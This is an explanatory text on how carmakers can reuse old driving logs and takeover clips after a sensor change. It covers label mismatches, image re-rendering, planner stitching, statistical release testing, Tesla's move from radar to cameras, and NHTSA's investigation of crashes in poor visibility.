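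Even accurate labels can go out of date. KITTI, an older public dataset, labels an object only if its box is at least 25 pixels high. A car 1.5 metres high meets this limit up to about 88 metres away with the 1,280-pixel camera from the earlier example, and up to about 199 metres away with the 2,896-pixel camera. If engineers convert the old images but keep the old labels, every car between those distances will count as background, and the network will learn to ignore cars it could have detected.

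A sensor change can also hide labelled objects. If the carmaker moves a camera behind a pillar or removes a lidar, some of these objects are no longer visible to any sensor, and training on them teaches the network to guess. Bader and colleagues adjusted their labels to what each rig could see. They report 179,926 labelled objects for the ten-camera rig and 159,907 for the six-camera one. The second figure is also the exact sum of the three visibility classes they list for the ten-camera rig, so it may be an error. Accurate 3D labels make this adjustment easier, because a program can calculate whether the new sensors would have had a clear view of each object.

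The choice of events is the hardest mismatch to correct. As in the selection formula, the old log contains each situation x in proportion to how common it is, p(x), times its inclusion probability in the old car:

p(x) · π_old(x).

Suppose a company could convert each old clip into exactly what the new sensors would have recorded. The converted log would still cover the same situations, because π_old(x) depends on where the old model failed with the old sensors. A log from the new car would follow p(x) · π_new(x) instead. The converted van clip might show the van clearly in the lidar data, in which case it would record a mistake the new car wouldn't make. If the new car brakes for spray that the old one drove through without trouble, there is no takeover clip to convert, because the old drivers had no reason to take over.

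A background sample avoids this mismatch because the old model's failures did not affect which moments the car saved. If the old cars drove through spray, some of the random clips will show it. Engineers can use these clips to look for the new model's mistakes if they can work out what the new sensors would have recorded. This is a good reason to collect a background sample before the old hardware goes out of production.

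Researchers have studied a similar problem in active learning for text, where a model chooses which examples people should label and someone may later train a different model on them. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) describes experiments on this with pairs of models. According to *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023), the second model may do worse than if it had trained on a random sample, but the paper found that reusing the data was generally reasonable between language models of the same broad type. By analogy, a small change of camera might reduce the value of an old log only slightly, while replacing radar with lidar could reduce it much more.

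### Closed, kept and opened failures

To decide which old takeovers are still useful, engineers can sort the failures into classes according to how the sensor change affects them. The change closes a class if the new car no longer makes the mistake, keeps it if the mistake continues, and opens it if the mistake is new. The following invented figures are for a car that gains a better camera and a lidar, with the same distance driven before and after the change.

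| Class | Example | Errors in the old car | Errors in the new car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Missing an unlit van at dusk | 600 | 0 |
| Kept | Reacting late to a cyclist who emerges from behind a lorry | 300 | 300 |
| Opened | Braking for spray that the lidar detects as an obstacle | 0 | 200 |

If each of the old car's errors had the same chance of entering the log, two-thirds of the old takeovers show a failure that the new car doesn't have. The other third show late reactions to cyclists, which make up 60% of the new car's errors. The remaining 40% are braking for spray, which doesn't appear in the log. Deleting the clips of the failure that the new car doesn't have would leave only late reactions to cyclists. Reweighting wouldn't help either, because braking for spray had no chance of being logged.

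Removing a sensor can also introduce a new class of errors. Suppose the old car used radar to help it follow traffic in fog, and the new car has only cameras. The old log contains few takeovers in fog because the radar prevented the errors that would have led to them. A team that looked only at takeovers could conclude that the system handles fog well.

The classes have to be narrow for the sorting to work. "Missed pedestrians" is too broad, because a new camera may solve the problem at one distance but not at another. If the old network tended to miss people less than ten pixels wide, it tended to miss them beyond about 73 metres with the 1,280-pixel camera. With the 2,896-pixel camera, people are ten pixels wide at about 166 metres. Misses between those distances may belong to the closed class, but only if the network receives the full image and has learned to use it. Misses beyond 166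 metres belong to the kept class. These assignments are only predictions until someone has tested the new car.

Deleting the closed clips would also be a mistake. The van belongs to the closed class only while the lidar works. If dirt covers the lidar, or the car switches it off after a fault, the new car has to find the van with its camera alone. The old takeovers may then again be the best examples of what the car could miss.

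## Reusing old logs with new sensors

Storing old clips is cheap, but making them useful for a car with different sensors takes work. Methods range from shrinking the new camera's images to driving the same roads again, and the cheaper ones usually keep more of the old car's limitations.

### What stays useful in an old clip

Suppose the old car that met the unlit van had only cameras, and the new car has a better camera and a lidar. This sensor change affects some parts of the clip much more than others.

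| Part of the clip | Use for the new car |
|---|---|
| Place, time and weather | Still valid, unless the road has changed |
| Positions of other road users in metres | Still valid if the labels are accurate |
| The driver's braking and steering | Still a sensible response, if the new car handles similarly |
| Camera images | Wrong resolution, viewpoint or colours |
| Lidar data | None, because the old car had no lidar |
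| Calibration | Wrong for the new car, but necessary for converting the images |
| The old model's outputs | A poor guide to the new model's mistakes, but the only record of the old one's |

The driver reacted to the view through the windscreen, so new sensors don't make the response wrong. A different vehicle might make it wrong, because a gap that a small car drove through may be too narrow for a van. Bader and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulated benchmark by recording every path with the largest vehicle. A carmaker has to check that each old path suits the new car's width, brakes and turning circle.

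The timing of the takeover is less useful than the driver's response. The driver braked 80 metres from the van because the old system hadn't braked, and a new system that brakes at 140 metres would never get that close without braking. It is safer to reuse the scene from the moment the van came into view, with a training target built for that moment.

### Making the new camera imitate the old one

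The option that takes the least work is to keep the old model and convert the new car's images to the old camera's format. For example, if the new camera has twice as many pixels in each direction, software can average each two-by-two block of pixels into one. The old training data and labels remain usable.

This assumes that the new camera records everything the old one did, from the same position. Software can correct for a different lens or angle. For every pixel u in the imitated image, it works out the direction from which light would have reached that pixel, then copies the colour from the matching place in the real image:

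I_imitated(u) = I_real(f(K⁻¹u)).

Here K⁻¹ turns a pixel of the imitated camera into a direction, and f gives the point where the real lens focuses light from that direction. *ReDrive* (2026) used this method to make wide-angle video resemble footage from the front camera of nuPlan, a public driving dataset. It discarded clips whose view was too narrow to fill the imitated image.

The method can't correct for a change in the camera's position. A camera mounted 30 cm higher may record a child whom a low wall would have hidden from the old camera, and rearranging the new image's pixels won't reproduce the old camera's view.

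Imitation also discards much of the detail that the company paid for. Tesla's Hardware 3 cars have 1.2-megapixel cameras and its Hardware 4 cars have 5-megapixel cameras, according to InsideEVs, so matching the old pixel count would discard about three-quarters of the pixels. In 2023, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have to retrain FSD from scratch for Hardware 4 because the cameras were different, Torque News reports. But when version 12 reached customers, he said that "all training is for Hardware 3, with HW4 running in emulation mode", according to Notebookcheck. He didn't explain in that remark how the emulation worked, but it could have involved shrinking the images.

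By version 12.5, in 2024, the order had reversed, and Tesla released the software first to Model Ys with Hardware 4. Electrek reports that Musk said the network had five times as many parameters and that running it on Hardware 3 would take extra work. Visconti's *The HW3 ghost* reports that Musk said on Tesla's earnings call for the first quarter of 2026 that Hardware 3 could not handle unsupervised driving. If older cars end up with older or smaller models, their takeovers will reflect those models' mistakes as well as the limits of the cars' cameras, which makes the clips even less relevant to the new car.

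### Training on old and new recordings together

Engineers can instead train one network on recordings from both cars. They need labelled clips from the new car, and at first they will have few. With four million old frames and 40,000 new ones, a random draw would be 99% old. If they draw equally from both sets, as *ReDrive* did with its three datasets, the network trains on each new frame 100 times as often as on each old one and may memorise it. The best balance is probably in between, and engineers can look for it by testing on new-car clips kept out of training.

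Comma.ai, which develops openpilot and the devices that run it, faces this problem with each new device. Its dataset *comma 1M* covers several generations of device with different cameras. The newest, the comma four, has its driver-facing camera in a different position from the two models before it. The company is therefore gradually adding comma four clips to the training set for its driver-monitoring model, according to the release notes for *openpilot 0.10.3*. In the notes, the company asks new owners to turn on uploads from this camera, so the clips come only from owners who agree, which could introduce another selection bias.

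Mixing can also work for a planner that receives the positions and speeds of objects instead of images. *Powering Data-Driven Autonomy at Scale with Camera Data* (Platinsky, Grimmett and Del Pero, 2022) describes how a team at Woven Planet, now Woven by Toyota, took a planner trained on driving recorded with lidar and radar and added examples of stopping behind another vehicle, recorded with cheap stereo cameras. The planner initially did 15% worse because the perception software for the camera data wasn't accurate enough. If such software overestimates the gap to the car ahead by three metres, a driver who stops four metres behind that car appears to stop seven metres behind it, and the planner learns to leave too much space.

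After nine months of perception work, the camera data improved the planner by 42% in this scenario and 5% overall. The planner did about as well with mostly camera data as with the expensive data alone. These are the company's own figures, and its post doesn't define the performance measure. The initial loss is probably the most credible figure, since a company has little reason to invent a loss.

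Waymo's claims are broader and harder to check. Its sixth-generation robotaxi system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Waymo (2024) claims that learning from earlier hardware generations "drastically reduces the miles needed" to train and validate its models. Waymo (2026) adds that the system uses 17-megapixel cameras, fewer than half as many as the previous generation had, and that the company can generalise its AI to different vehicles. Waymo does not give the number of miles saved or explain how it transferred the data in either post. Wayve, a British developer of driving software, similarly claims that training on varied vehicles and sensors lets its AI adapt to new environments in weeks, according to *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a page published by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital.

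### Converting every sensor to one overhead map

Before planning, a network can also convert each car's data to a common form, usually a grid that represents the road from above. The calibration shows where each camera pixel or lidar point belongs on the grid, so an object 40 metres ahead and two metres to the left should occupy the same cell whichever sensor detected it. The later layers can then train on data from both old and new cars.

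Ren and colleagues convert data from their single-lidar and dual-lidar cars to a unified representation, so that one model can train on takeovers from both. They don't report separate results for the two kinds of car, so it is unclear whether both benefited equally.

The grid has the same layout for every car, but its contents depend on the sensors. A second lidar adds points to many cells, and a sharper camera gives stronger evidence of distant objects. A planner trained on the old car's logs may have learned how a van usually looks in that car's grid, and may misjudge the same van in data from the new sensors. The method also can't fill cells that no old sensor covered.

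### Re-rendering old scenes

Re-rendering converts the recordings themselves. A program builds a 3D model of the scene from all the frames in a clip, then generates the images that the new car's cameras would have recorded. One technique is Gaussian splatting. Another is the neural radiance field, or NeRF, a network that stores the colour and opacity of each point in the scene. Both calculate the colour of a pixel by following a ray into the scene:

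C = Σ_i c_i α_i Π_{j<i}(1 − α_j),

where c_i is the colour of the i-th point or blob along the ray and α_i is its opacity. The product is the share of light that gets past everything in front. The program adjusts the colours and opacities until the rendered images match the recorded ones, then starts the rays from the new camera's position.

A company can start adapting old logs to a new car's cameras before the car exists. NVIDIA describes a workflow that uses its NuRec software to render the logged scenes as the new cameras would see them. The workflow requires synchronised video, each camera's calibration and mounting position, the car's position over time, and the tracks of moving objects. A company that saved only the video would have to reconstruct the rest. NVIDIA says that training on the rendered images improved detection precision and recall for a new car model in an internal project.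 However, NVIDIA is promoting its own product, and it compared the result with a detector that had no training for the new cameras, which is a weak baseline.

Wayve generates scenes with its GAIA models instead. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Wayve trained GAIA-2 on recordings from cars and vans with various sensor configurations, and that GAIA-3 adds "embodiment transfer", which Wayve uses to evaluate driving consistently across vehicles with different sensor rigs. Wayve claims that its early simulated tests closely match real-world results.

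### The CamShift experiment

The most detailed public test of re-rendering is *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, by researchers from Mercedes-Benz and two German universities. They used the CARLA simulator to create CamShift, a dataset of 700 training scenes and 150 test scenes. Six cameras recorded each scene from positions typical of an SUV, and six more from positions typical of a small car. The small car's cameras were 50 cm lower and closer together but otherwise identical, so differences in traffic, weather or image quality can't explain the results.

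The researchers trained six detectors on the SUV images and tested them on the small-car images. They then rebuilt the SUV scenes with a NeRF, rendered them from the small car's camera positions and retrained the detectors. The table gives each detector's mAP out of 100, always on the small-car images.

| Detector | Trained on small-car images | Trained on SUV images | Trained on re-rendered images |
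|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |

Moving the cameras lowered the detectors' scores by 18.5 points on average, and re-rendering recovered 10.7 of those points. The average error in an object's position rose by 0.34 metres after the move, but by only 0.09 metres with re-rendering. Training on small-car images and testing on SUV images caused similar losses.

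The two BEVFormer detectors lost the least performance in the move. They start from fixed cells in an overhead grid and use the camera's geometry to find the matching part of each image. BEVDet lost more. It works in the opposite direction, estimating the depth of image features and projecting them onto a grid. DETR3D, PETR and StreamPETR start from a set of possible object positions and refine them in steps. The researchers think these steps adapt too closely to the cameras used in training. Using earlier frames, as StreamPETR and BEVFormer do, didn't help.

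Re-rendering recovered between 70% and 82% of the loss for DETR3D, PETR and StreamPETR, but almost none of it for BEVDet. A further test suggests that BEVDet is more sensitive to the rendering itself. After training on SUV images re-rendered from their original positions, BEVDet scored 24.6 on the original SUV images, compared with 44.2 after training on the originals. That is a drop of about 20 points, while the other detectors lost only four to six. A carmaker can run the same test on its own model before the new car exists, and should probably do so before converting a whole log.

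Both BEVFormer detectors performed better without re-rendering than all the other detectors did with it. In this experiment, the choice of architecture therefore mattered more than re-rendering, although changing the architecture of an existing system would be expensive.

The method's rendering program also needs a 3D box around each moving object to separate it from the background. The simulator supplied accurate boxes, but a takeover log may have only those produced by the old model. If that model missed a moving car, the program could smear the car into the road. Building each scene took about 1.5 hours. At that rate, the 11,162 takeover segments used by Ren and colleagues would take about a week on 100 machines, or more if the clips are longer than the study's. The study tested only a change in camera position, so it doesn't show how well re-rendering handles a new lens, sharper images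 or bad weather.

### What the old sensor never recorded

A re-rendered image can't contain more information about a scene than the recording it came from. Let S be the real scene, X the old recording and Y anything that a program calculates from X. The data-processing inequality states that

I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; X),

where I measures how much information one thing gives about another. A program trained on other drives can add knowledge of what vans usually look like, but it can't establish whether there was a van on this stretch of road.

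However, X is the whole clip rather than a single frame. The van looks much larger in the late frames, and the program can use them to draw the distant van more sharply, which may make it too easy to see. The car's headlights illuminate the van at 30 metres but may barely reach it at 150. If the program stores the brightly lit colours as part of the scene, it will draw a brightly lit van in the distance, and the network will train on an easier version of the situation it needs to learn. Engineers should compare the brightness and contrast of distant objects in the rendered frames with those in the original recording.

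If the new car has a side camera covering an area that the old cameras never recorded, later frames from the old logs can't show that area either. NVIDIA warns that its clean-up software can't recover parts of a scene that are missing from the reconstruction, and that it is no substitute for testing with the new camera.

Lidar data is even harder to reconstruct from video, because it depends on how surfaces reflect laser light. *Sensor2Sensor* (2026) describes a generative model trained on paired recordings to convert dashcam video into camera and lidar data for a full sensor suite. The researchers applied it to videos of crashes and near-collisions at night, and asked people to judge the results for realism and similarity to the input. The generated lidar data is a plausible guess rather than a measurement. If the dashcam recorded only darkness where the van stood, the model has no basis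 for placing a van there, and a person comparing the output with the video wouldn't notice that it was missing. The model can reproduce false lidar detections from spray only if it has learned when they occur.

### Collecting again

New recordings are the only way to obtain a signal that the old sensors didn't capture, but they are the most expensive option. Fifty test cars driving eight hours a day for 250 days would record 100,000 hours. If the model misses an unlit van once every 10,000 hours, a year of this driving would yield about ten examples.

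Old clips can make collecting data with the new sensors more efficient because they show where and when difficult situations occurred. The company could send new cars to the same places at the same time of day. Some of these cars should carry both sensor suites, so that engineers can compare re-rendered images with real ones from the same moment. A team that only revisits old takeovers would still miss mistakes that only the new car makes.

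### Labelling with the outgoing sensor

A sensor can still supply training labels after a carmaker decides to remove it from new cars. Radar measures distance and speed directly, so engineers can pair each camera image with the radar's measurement and train a network to estimate the same values from images alone.

In 2021, Tesla trained a camera-only system on images it had labelled using human annotators, the old radar and neural networks too large to run in a car, according to Dynamically Typed. Karpathy said this system significantly outperformed the earlier one with radar, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*. Kilian Weinberger, a computer-vision researcher at Cornell University, thought the decision to drop radar made sense. Leaf Jiang, who runs a company that makes a competing camera system, warned that a network that infers distance from appearance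 could confuse an adult at 50 metres with a child at 25.

The old sensor's errors can also get into the labels. Suppose the radar reports r = d + e, where d is the true distance and e the error. If engineers train the network to minimise the squared error, its best output for an image x is

E(r | x) = E(d | x) + E(e | x).

Random errors average out, but errors related to something visible in the image do not. If the radar often falsely detects an obstacle under steel bridges, a network trained to copy its output will learn to make the same mistake.

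If the radar's software discards stationary objects to avoid false alarms at bridges, engineers who treat the absence of a radar detection as an empty road will train the camera network to ignore a stopped, unlit van. They should instead use radar to measure the distance and speed of objects that other evidence has confirmed, and treat areas without a radar detection as unknown. They should also exclude from the camera's training labels any cars that the radar detected through fog but that the image doesn't show.

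This works only if the old and new sensors record at the same time. If a carmaker replaces its cameras and removes the radar in the same update, no customer's car will have both the new cameras and the old radar. The company would have to build test cars with both.

### Keeping the old planner

A company that retrained only its planner on takeovers, as Ren and colleagues did, may want to keep that planner even if the new sensors need a new perception network. Connecting the old planner to the new network usually fails. A perception network describes the scene as a set of numbers called features, and its training doesn't fix what each number represents. If the seventh number rose for an obstacle ahead in the old network but describes the bend in the road in the new one, the planner might respond to a bend as if it were an obstacle.

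Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, tested a small converter between the two, called a stitcher. Let p₁ and p₂ be the old and new perception networks, o₁ and o₂ the same moment recorded by the old and new sensors, and π the old planner. The goal is to find a conversion T for which

π(T(p₂(o₂))) ≈ π(p₁(o₁)),

so that the old planner behaves as it did before the change.

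The simplest stitcher is linear, T(z) = Az + b. The researchers chose A and b to minimise the squared difference between the converted new features and the old ones across 2,048 pairs. A convolutional stitcher applies the same 32-by-32 matrix at every position in the feature map, then normalises the result. They trained it on labelled scenes, using the old network's decoder to turn the converted features into an overhead map. Neither method changes the planner.

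The tests took place in the CARLA simulator, on routes about 300 metres long with a right turn into dense traffic at a junction without traffic lights. The original system had a driving score of 98.6 out of 100. The table gives the scores after three changes to its perception.

| Change to perception | No repair | Linear stitcher | Convolutional stitcher | Planner retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
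| Same sensors, new random starting weights | 34.9 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| Six cameras instead of four | 15.3 | 43.8 | 91.2 | 97.6 |
| Training on real images, driving in the simulator | 34.8 | 35.6 | 89.9 | 35.1 |

In the first case, the new network used the same sensors, data and labels as the old one and differed only in its random starting weights. The planner still lost nearly two-thirds of its score. A carmaker should therefore expect to repair or retrain the planner after retraining perception from scratch, even if no sensor has changed.

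The second case is closest to a new sensor suite. The old car had four cameras with a 120-degree view, and the new one had six in different positions, mostly with a 70-degree view. Both had a lidar. The convolutional stitcher recovered 91% of the lost score and took 0.91 hours, compared with 22.18 hours for retraining the planner. It also needed no further practice driving in the simulator, whereas retraining needed 70,000 steps. Retraining still scored 6.4 points higher, which could matter a great deal if the difference came from collisions.

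The third result is harder to interpret. The perception network had learned from real images in nuScenes and performed poorly on simulated ones. Li and colleagues conclude that its features still contained the useful information, but in a form the planner couldn't use. The stitcher is probably too small to have learned to recognise traffic by itself, which supports this explanation. However, the stitcher trained on labelled simulator scenes, while the retrained planner had to learn from driving rewards, so the comparison partly reflects this difference in training.

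To collect paired recordings for the linear stitcher, a real fleet would need at least one car carrying both sensor suites. At ten frames a second, 2,048 pairs are less than four minutes of driving, but a useful set must cover many kinds of road and weather. The convolutional version can train without pairs but needs labelled data from the new sensors. The study covered only one type of junction, so it doesn't show whether a stitched planner would brake for a van on a motorway.

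Stitching can preserve what the planner learned from old takeovers, but it limits what the planner can gain from the new sensors. If the old perception network never represented vehicles more than 150 metres away, its features may be unable to represent a van that the new lidar detects at 200 metres. To use the extra range, the company would have to retrain the planner with the new features.

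## Checking for new blind spots before and after release

A model adapted to new sensors can pass every test built from the old log and still fail in situations missing from that log, so engineers have to look for failures in the new car itself. The usual checks start with recorded scenes and end with customers driving the car on the road. Finding a failure early is cheaper and safer.

### Replaying past failures

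Engineers can first test the new car in the situations where the old one failed. They can run the new model on re-rendered clips, or park an unlit van on a test track at dusk and drive the new car towards it. Track tests are slower, but they use the real sensors.

A team that recreates logged takeovers on a test track to check a new system should run the old system through the same test. Suppose the old system fails to detect a van on half of its approaches. The log contains only those failures, so the old system seems to fail every time, although it would pass half of the track runs. If the new system also passes half, it is no better, but a team that tested only the new system would report that it had fixed half of the old failures.

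Replay can show whether the sensor change fixed a class of failures, but it can't reveal a new class that the change introduced. The passed tests are also worth repeating with the new lidar covered or switched off.

### Driving with both sensor suites

A test car that carries both sensor suites records every moment twice, so traffic, weather and the driver can't explain any difference between their results. In an invented example, engineers have confirmed 1,000 stationary objects along the route with a separate high-resolution lidar.

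| | New suite detects | New suite misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old suite detects | 930 | 18 |
| Old suite misses | 40 | 12 |

The new suite misses 30 objects and the old one misses 52, so the new suite is better overall. But the old suite would have detected 18 of those 30. If 15 of the 18 stood in front of a low sun, the team has found a blind spot that the totals don't show. Without the separate lidar, nobody would know about the 12 objects that both suites missed.

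A company that plans to remove a sensor should keep it on these test cars and drive them in the weather where it helped most. The method's main limit is that only one system can control the car at a time, so the tests show much less about how the two systems drive than about what they detect.

### Testing by condition

An average over all driving mostly reflects clear days, so engineers need separate results for glare, fog, night and distance. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla about crashes in poor visibility, provides a useful checklist. The agency asks how far away the system can detect an object, how far away it can classify one, and how accurately it measures relative speed. It requests each figure for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. A tester could add darkness and combinations such as fog at night.

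The system also has to detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras, and this needs a separate test. Suppose fog limits the cameras to 60 metres on a motorway. At 110 km/h, a driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes as hard as the driver in the van example needs about 140 metres to stop, so a warning given when the van appears is too late. The system has to detect the fog before any hazard is in view, then slow down or return control to the driver.

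Testers can time this in stages. NHTSA asks Tesla for the time from when an obscurity first comes into view to when the system recognises it, and then to the alert and the switch-off. It also asks whether changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility affected the number of missed detections.

### Running the new system in shadow mode

Cars in the old fleet can't run the new system in shadow mode because they lack the new sensors. The company can instead sell the new car with the assistance limited or switched off at first, and run the new model in the background while customers drive. If a driver brakes for a stopped van that isn't in the model's object list, the car saves a clip.

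Shadow mode only requires the driver to drive normally, but it does not show how closely these customers will watch once the assistance is on.

### Releasing in stages

The company can then switch the system on for a small group of cars and add more if the results are good. Tesla releases software in waves. Its Automatic Collision Evasion feature lets FSD intervene to avoid a crash even when the driver is in control. Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026) reports that the feature reached customers through a series of builds in September 2026. Paul's *Tesla’s FSD Push In Europe Hits Another Snag* reports that Tesla also gave FSD version 15 to select customers before a wider release expected in December.

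Early groups of volunteers or enthusiasts can mislead, because they may watch the system more closely than later customers will. Choosing cars at random from all eligible ones avoids this. Season also matters, because a first stage that runs from June to August contains little fog and no snow. The company should either wait for a winter or keep the system off in conditions it hasn't yet tested.

Each stage needs a fresh background sample with extra clips from fog, glare and night, along with a record of how likely the car was to save each clip. Engineers should also decide in advance which results would stop the release, because a bad result is too easy to explain away after the launch date has been announced.

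### How many kilometres without a failure

Suppose the new cars drive n kilometres without a failure. If failures occur independently at an average rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none is

P(no failures) = e^(−λn).

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate λ is the rate at which the chance of driving n km without a failure, e^(−λn), falls to 5%. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. The cars therefore have to drive about 300,000 km without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100,000 km. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n and the required distance to about 470,000 km.

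Even a system whose true failure rate is one per 200,000 km, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of driving 300,000 km without a failure. The team should plan to drive more than the minimum and set the distance in advance, because stopping when the results look good would invalidate the bound.

The kilometres also have to come from the conditions being tested. If fog accounts for 1% of driving, collecting 300,000 km in fog takes 30 million km of driving in total. The 50 test cars in the earlier example would drive about 6 million km a year at an average of 60 km/h, so they would need five years. If the company raised the share to 20% by sending them to foggy regions, they would need about three months. But 300,000 km on the same few roads is weaker evidence than the formula implies, since a car that handles a bend once will probably handle it again.

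The same rule applies to track tests, with runs in place of kilometres. If the car detects the van on all 30 approaches in artificial fog, it could still miss up to about 10% of such vans. After 300 successful approaches, that upper limit falls to 1%.

All this assumes that somebody would notice every failure. If the company detects only a fraction q of them, the bound becomes

λ < 3/(qn).

This is a serious problem for a new fleet whose takeover log starts empty. Suppose 2,000 new cars each drive 1,000 km with the assistance on in the first month, and 1% of that distance, or 20,000 km, is in fog. If 2% of errors enter the log and none of the logged errors occurred in fog, the 95% upper bound on the error rate in fog is 3/(0.02 × 20,000) = 0.0075 per kilometre. The new system could be making an error every 133 km in fog, and there would still be a 5% chance that the log contained none of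 them.

The old fleet's millions of kilometres don't help much, because those cars had different sensors. But if the company keeps the raw data from its test drives with the new sensors, it can run each new version of the perception network on those recordings and check for missed objects without driving the distance again. It can't test driving decisions this way, and a network tuned repeatedly on the same recordings will eventually do better on them than on the road.

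### Comparing takeover rates between hardware generations

Once both generations are on the road, a comparison of their takeover rates will be hard to interpret because much more than the hardware differs.

The mix of roads alone can change the takeover rate. Suppose drivers of both generations of car take over twice per 1,000 km on motorways and 20 times per 1,000 km in cities. If the old cars do half of their assisted driving in cities, their overall rate is 11 per 1,000 km. If the new cars do only a fifth of theirs in cities, because many of their drivers commute long distances, their overall rate is 5.6. That is about half the old rate, even though drivers take over just as often on each kind of road.

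Software also varies with the hardware. Teslarati reports that Tesla's Hardware 4 cars receive FSD 14.3, while Hardware 3 cars receive a reduced version called 14.2 Lite. Automatic Collision Evasion works only on Hardware 4, where it can switch FSD back on if the driver seems to have switched it off by accident. During an evasive manoeuvre, light braking doesn't cancel the system, and the driver has to steer firmly instead. The same press of the brake could therefore count as a takeover in an older car but not in a newer one. A log that includes only takeovers in which the assistance stays off for at least a second, as ADAS-TO does, might also omit an accidental switch-off that the newer car quickly reversed.

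The most troublesome difference is attention. The following invented figures are for 10,000 km of assisted driving in each generation.

| | Old hardware | New hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers for route, comfort or preference | 700 | 400 |
| Errors that drivers corrected | 200 | 120 |
| **All takeovers** | **900** | **520** |
| Errors that nobody corrected | 100 | 180 |
| **All errors** | **300** | **300** |

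The takeover rate falls by 42%, partly because the new car chooses its lanes better. Drivers also find it smoother and trust it more, so they correct 40% of its errors, down from 67%. The model makes as many errors as before, so silent failures, the errors drivers don't correct, rise by 80%.

A large enough background sample can reveal this. At an average speed of 60 km/h, 5,000 random 20-second clips cover about 1,670 km. With that many clips from each generation, reviewers who missed nothing would expect to find about 17 silent failures in the old cars and 30 in the new ones, which is barely enough to tell the two apart. With 20,000 clips from each, they would expect about 67 and 120, which is a clear difference.

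The company can compare takeovers more fairly by lending each driver both an old and a new car, in random order, with software as similar as possible, and comparing drives on similar roads in similar weather. This removes most differences between owners and routes, but drivers may still trust one car more than the other.

### Why Tesla removed radar

The best-documented sensor change in customers' cars is Tesla's move from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which began in mid-2021 under the name Tesla Vision. Tesla also switched off the radar in older cars through a software update, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

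Jalopnik quotes Musk's explanation that "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio), meaning that radar made the combined picture worse. He also argued that humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial networks are the only route to a general solution.

The first argument can be correct for a particular system. Suppose the camera's distance estimates have a typical error of 2 metres, while the radar's have an error of 6 metres near steel bridges. If the errors are independent and the software gives both sensors equal weight, the combined error is √(2² + 6²)/2, or about 3.2 metres, so the software would do better with the camera alone. Software that weighted each sensor according to its accuracy would do slightly better with both. Radar's value also depends on the weather. In dense fog, the camera's error might be 20 metres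 and the radar's only 1 metre, but an average taken mostly over clear days would barely reflect this difference.

People can drive by sight, but they also crash in fog and glare. Radar has faults too, including false reflections, so removing it could plausibly have made the car better in some conditions and worse in others.

Tesla has made further claims for its cameras since Karpathy's favourable comparison in 2021. On an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said that "direct photon-counting" eliminated its cameras' degradation in glare. In posts collected by NHTSA, the company wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions".

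Tesla also publishes collision figures. Cars using FSD in North America drove about 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between collisions that deployed an airbag, according to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026). Tesla compares this with a US average of about 699,000 miles, which gives FSD a roughly sevenfold advantage. The advantage falls to between 2.4 and 2.7 times when the comparison is with manually driven Teslas that have safety features such as automatic emergency braking, which drove about 2.1 million miles between such collisions. This comparison still doesn't account for differences in roads and drivers, or for the gaps in telematics that Senator Markey's office criticises in a letter about Tesla's data.

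None of these figures separate fog or glare from other driving. If 1% of driving were in fog and fog made collisions ten times as likely, the overall collision rate would be only 9% higher than if fog added no risk. The figures also compare FSD with manual driving, not cameras alone with cameras plus radar.

### NHTSA's visibility investigation

When Tesla began to remove radar, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility with FSD on. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The upgrade raised the estimated number of vehicles under investigation from 2.4 million to 3.2 million, partly by adding newer model years.

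By then, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, including one that was fatal and one that caused an injury. It learned of seven from mandatory crash reports or the media, and of two from the manufacturer. NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system didn't detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash.

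Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it. NHTSA doesn't say how many of these crashes there were, and it doesn't say that this happened in all nine crashes in the main count. Losing a vehicle is a perception failure, separate from the failure to warn, although the same glare or dust could cause both.

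Tesla started developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. It later estimated that the update, if installed, may have affected three of the nine crashes. This estimate is a version of the replay check, and it supports the update only weakly. "May have affected" could mean only an earlier warning, and even Tesla did not claim any effect on the other six crashes. Nine crashes are also far too few, and too unlike a random sample, to estimate how often the update would help. NHTSA has concerns about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated", and the new analysis will examine six more recent incidents.

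The count of nine may be too low. Tesla described internal "data and labeling limitations" that prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD on, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. In a separate audit, NHTSA (2025) is examining crash reports that Tesla submitted months late, which Tesla attributed to a data-collection problem that it says it has fixed. If a company's ability to find its own crashes changes over time, the number it reports may rise or fall after a sensor change even if the actual number of crashes does not.

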